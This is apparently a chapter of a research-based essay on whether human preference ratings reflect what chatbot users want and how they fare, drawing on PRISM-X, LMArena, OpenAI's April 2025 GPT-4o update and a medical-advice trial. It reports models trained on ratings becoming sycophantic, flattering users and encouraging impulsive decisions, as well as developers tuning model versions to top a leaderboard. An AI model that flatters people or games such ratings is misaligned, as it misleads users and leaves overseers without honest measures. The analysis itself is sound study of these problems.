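In *PRISM-X*, the raters and the users were the same people. The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings from 2023. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, while the other also learned a short code for each participant that adjusted its answers to that person. In 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the unmodified Llama model and to a model that was given a written description of the participant it was talking to.

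People preferred the personalised version's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled version's 28.5%, the unmodified model's 22.0%, and that of the model with the description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised version 5.8 points higher than the unmodified model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled version 4.3 points higher, about three-quarters of the personalised version's gain. These results do not show that the diversity of the pool was responsible for the pooled version's gain, because the researchers did not train a version on a narrow group's ratings for comparison.

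The conditions were favourable for ratings to carry over to use. Although two years had passed and the share of these participants who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, 92% agreed that their original description of what they wanted from AI still applied. The experiment provides less evidence about users who had never rated anything, or about the roughly 970 participants who did not take part again.

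The experiment also tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the participants. GPT-4o read each person's real conversations and role-played that person. Overall, it ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the participants did, but it identified a person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings pointed to the same favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may be adequate for choosing between models, but they predict individual people's preferences poorly.

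The models learned, in part, to write longer answers. First answers from the two trained versions averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled version's advantage, but the personalised version kept a significant lead over the unmodified model.

The trained versions also became more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people too readily, and more inclined to act like a friend. Another language model scored both traits on ten-point scales; sycophancy rose by 0.50 and relationship-seeking by 0.63. Participants rated conversations higher when they showed more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for length. The whole session took 52 minutes on average, and the researchers warn that traits people reward over such a short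 time may harm them in the long run.

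## Whether ratings predict what users want and how they fare

Unlike the participants in PRISM-X, most people who use a chatbot have never rated anything for its developer, so the developer has to find out whether the raters' tasks and tastes match those of other users. Records of how people use released products provide some of the evidence.

### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

In 2025, OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. According to a United Nations University summary, about 80% of early adopters had typically masculine first names, but by mid-2025 a slight majority of active users had typically feminine ones. Use was growing disproportionately in countries with a GDP of $10,000 to $40,000 per person.

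The most popular uses were writing and practical guidance, followed closely by looking for information, and personal use had grown relative to work. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, another summary, reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. Early rating pools were also young, with about three-quarters of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey under 35, but this is less unusual than it seems given how many of the messages came from young users.

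But an age group's share of messages can differ from its share of users. If people aged 18 to 25 each sent twice as many messages as other users, they would make up only about 30% of users. A developer who matches raters to messages gives heavy users more influence, while one who matches raters to users gives somebody who asks one question a week the same weight as a heavy user.

The mismatch in language and country is larger. About 96% of the InstructGPT prompts were in English, all of PRISM's participants spoke English, and HUMAINE's balanced groups came only from the US and UK. The user population also changes. A pool that matched ChatGPT's early adopters would have been about four-fifths male and would now be badly out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that growth had spread further across age groups and countries, and that the share of users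 with typically feminine names had continued to rise.

These figures are rougher than readers might expect from the number of conversations. OpenAI infers gender from first names and relies on users to report their age. It also assigns each user the language it detects in the largest share of their messages, so someone who writes 55% in English and 45% in Hindi counts as an English speaker. The 2026 figures leave out business and education accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they understate use at work and in education.

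Scale AI, which supplies raters, has studied how its own contributors use chatbots in their everyday lives. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sorted 583,043 of the contributors' prompts by the writer's latest job title. Healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the prompts about health. They wrote 24% of those about surgery but fewer than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue, which mattered more to everyone else. Doctors may therefore be well suited to judging medical answers but not to choosing the questions.

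Gu and colleagues also found that profession affected which model people voted for after adjusting for topic. On coding tasks, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other people did. The overall test was highly significant, but they do not mention in their post adjusting for people who voted many times. If repeat voting inflated the topic-adjusted test statistic by just over a quarter, correcting for it would leave the result short of significance at the usual threshold.

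### Voters who choose themselves

LMArena, now called Arena, gets its ratings from people who choose to visit its website. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn all votes into a ranking, which AI companies and the press follow closely.

Most of what outsiders know about LMArena's voters comes from the company. About 25% of users do software work for a living, according to the podcast Latent Space, which interviewed the chief executive in late 2025. LMArena (2025) counted more than 100 languages in data from April to July of that year. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, and LMArena classified about a third as hard.

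*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the fullest outside criticism of the site, argues that it gets too many puzzles and mathematics problems because many of its users are developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site's 12,000-character limit also excludes people who want help with a long document. About 20% of the prompts Cohere received from the site were duplicates or near-duplicates; Cohere employs several of the researchers.

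The voters' requests have also changed over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Such changes can affect the rankings because votes on models that have left the site still count. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. When D left before the second kind became common, B's early wins still counted, but the two were never compared on the tasks where D was stronger. The resulting ranking of the simulation's four models differed from the ranking when D stayed.

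Even a single visitor's votes can favour different models as a conversation goes on. After voting, a visitor can ask a follow-up question, and two newly chosen models continue from the winning answer. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds, and one session had 118 votes. Including the later rounds lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Gemini models did better in later rounds when they continued from a Gemini model's answer.

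### Choosing the version that voters like

Singh and colleagues mainly object to what companies do with the votes. They found that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions of its models on the site in the month before it launched Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can release the one with the best score, and the other scores stay private.

The best score among several versions is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. The paper's simulations suggest a larger benefit, but the figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 from 20 versions.

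Arena replied that the simulations used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test several versions. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

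Arena is right that new votes remove the luck, but they do not remove a real difference in how well a version suits the site's voters. Arena sees helping companies find their best model as a good thing, but "best" here means best liked by people who visit LMArena. Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Willison also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying on a podcast that tuning a version to rank near the top had been relatively easy, and that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. Willison was disappointed that an early reply from Arena did not address the incentive to submit many versions and publish only the winner.

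Singh and colleagues tried such tuning. They trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from LMArena. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, these copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that a language model judged the 500 answers, so the experiment did not measure real votes. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but the contrast between the two tests still suggests that a model can get better at this site's requests without becoming more knowledgeable.

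The votes partly reflect models' intelligence, not just their style. In a draft paper, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used LMArena data to separate models' intelligence from their tone and formatting. He attributes 61% of an estimated gain in the average user's welfare to greater intelligence, and 71% for coding. "Welfare" here means the value that people's choices imply, so the estimate assumes that people vote for what is good for them. LMArena users' votes against refusals of toxic requests are one reason to doubt that, and an OpenAI update in April 2025 gave another.

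### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the evidence the company had before the launch.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. The company had also given it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI required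 before a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease. After two days of monitoring, it had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A hypothetical example shows how a small change in weight could favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62 if user ratings make up 30% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 0.66 to 0.64 if they make up 40%. OpenAI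 called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

The people in the comparison test were real users doing whatever they normally did, so the usual complaint about stand-ins does not apply. A larger or more representative sample would probably have approved of the update too. In Egami and Hartman's terms, the test measured the wrong outcome in the right population.

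The expert testers were much less like typical users, but their reaction was the better warning. In Coyne's terms, they extended the designers' judgment. OpenAI chose them because they knew its written principles, which discourage sycophancy. One success does not show that such testers are reliable. OpenAI does not report how often they have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and a company that held back every model a tester found slightly odd might release very little.

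### Approval, considered judgment and benefit

A rating can stand for a person's immediate approval, their considered judgment or their long-term benefit. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a café. One answer praises their courage, and another points out that the plan leaves no money for rent after four months. The person may immediately approve of the praise but, after checking the figures and thinking it over, judge the warning to be better. The long-term benefit depends on whether either answer leaves them better off two years later, which they may never find out.

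Immediate approval, considered judgment and long-term benefit each require different evidence. A thumbs-up from an ordinary user directly measures immediate approval. To learn about considered judgment, a developer could ask the same user again a week later, when the user has the relevant facts, or ask someone who already knows them. A paid rater who checks an answer carefully may come closer to the user's considered judgment than the user's own thumbs-up does. To measure long-term benefit, the developer needs to track what happens to people, ideally after randomly assigning them to different models.

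In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and people can stay satisfied with bad financial advice for decades if they never learn how much better they could have done.

Users' immediate reactions to an answer, their judgments on reflection and how they fare often agree. For example, users dislike a wrong train time both at once and on reflection, and it can make them miss the train. These measures are most likely to conflict when users cannot check an answer, or when the comfortable answer is not the useful one. Ordinary ratings are therefore better evidence about answers on travel directions than about answers on a medical symptom or a failing marriage. OpenAI said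 one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how well people decide rather than how much they like the answers. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, in groups meant to reflect the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

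Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with a language model playing each patient.

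| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with chatbots named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

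The information got lost in two places. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any more symptoms. Then, even when the model named a relevant condition, many people left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

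A rater who judged the models' answers to the complete scenarios would have seen a relevant condition named nearly every time. That rating could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how patients fare, because patients write their own messages and have to act on the replies. Exam scores were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

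The simulated patients succeeded more often than real people, and their results varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Bean and colleagues also tested whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were easier for people. For every ten percentage points by which simulated patients did better at choosing an action, people did only 2 to 3.3 points better, depending on the model. Simulated and human success at naming conditions were unrelated.

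These slopes are imprecise, because each comes from ten scenarios. They would also be fairly low even if the simulation ranked the scenarios correctly, since simulated scores jumped between 0% and 100% while human scores varied less. But the simulation would have seriously misled a developer who wanted to know how many people would choose correctly. GPT-4o did better at imitating PRISM-X participants, but there it only had to rank four models by overall popularity.

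Bean and colleagues' participants were also stand-ins, who were paid £2.25 and were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a page of text can convey and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to read carefully. The models date from 2024, and far better ones have replaced them. The researchers doubted that better scores on medical tests would necessarily help real users. Only another trial with people could show whether newer models prompt users for missing symptoms and give clearer explanations of their advice.

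More recent evidence suggests that communication is still a problem. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for sources or study materials that contained a false statement. The models challenged the statement in 65.3% of their answers, but 29.4% of all answers mixed a challenge with praise or agreement. In an experiment with 300 crowdworkers, participants sometimes read answers that pushed back as neutral or even as agreement. A rater who checks only whether an answer contains a correction might therefore approve one that leaves the user with the same false belief.

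### People missing from the records

Records of use are good evidence of what people ask for. A developer can use them to choose prompts for raters that match the mix of real requests, and to notice when that mix changes. By randomly assigning users to the old or new model, a developer can also measure how the new model changes their behaviour. It is much harder to tell from these records whether people are better off, because someone may send more messages when the answers are helpful, when the first answer failed or when they are lonely.

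People who stop using a product usually stop rating it too. Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users like it and 400 do not. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the approval rate among those who remain rises from 60% to 75%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Flattery could make this worse, because if users who dislike flattery leave first, the remaining users will rate flattering responses more highly, and a model trained on those ratings will flatter them more.

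Researchers running a trial can count the people who leave. In Bean and colleagues' trial, 101 participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, at similar rates with and without a chatbot. A company can see which accounts become inactive, but not whether the person switched to a competitor, solved their problem or lost trust in the answers. It would have to ask them, and the angriest may not reply.

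Many people who stay never leave feedback. Arena reports more than 82 million votes from more than 700 million conversations in 2026, or about 12 votes for every 100 conversations. The share of conversations with a vote is probably lower, since some conversations have several votes. People who vote may be more interested in comparing models than other users are, or have stronger opinions about the answer. A developer could test this by asking a small random sample of users for a rating, following up with those who don't respond, and comparing the sample's ratings with unprompted ones.

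AI also affects people who don't use it. A recruiter might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that rejects job applicants quickly, but the applicants don't get to rate it. The same is true of a tenant whose landlord uses AI to write them a threatening letter, or a person whose partner is encouraged by a chatbot to end the relationship. Weighting users' ratings differently cannot represent these people, because their interests may conflict with the user's.

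Non-users also include people for whom the product works too badly to be worth using. If a chatbot makes many mistakes in Yoruba, few Yoruba speakers will use it, and demand will appear low in the records. The product itself has caused this failure of overlap. To find out what these people want, a developer would have to recruit them through a survey of the general population, give some of them a version that works in their language and see what they do with it.
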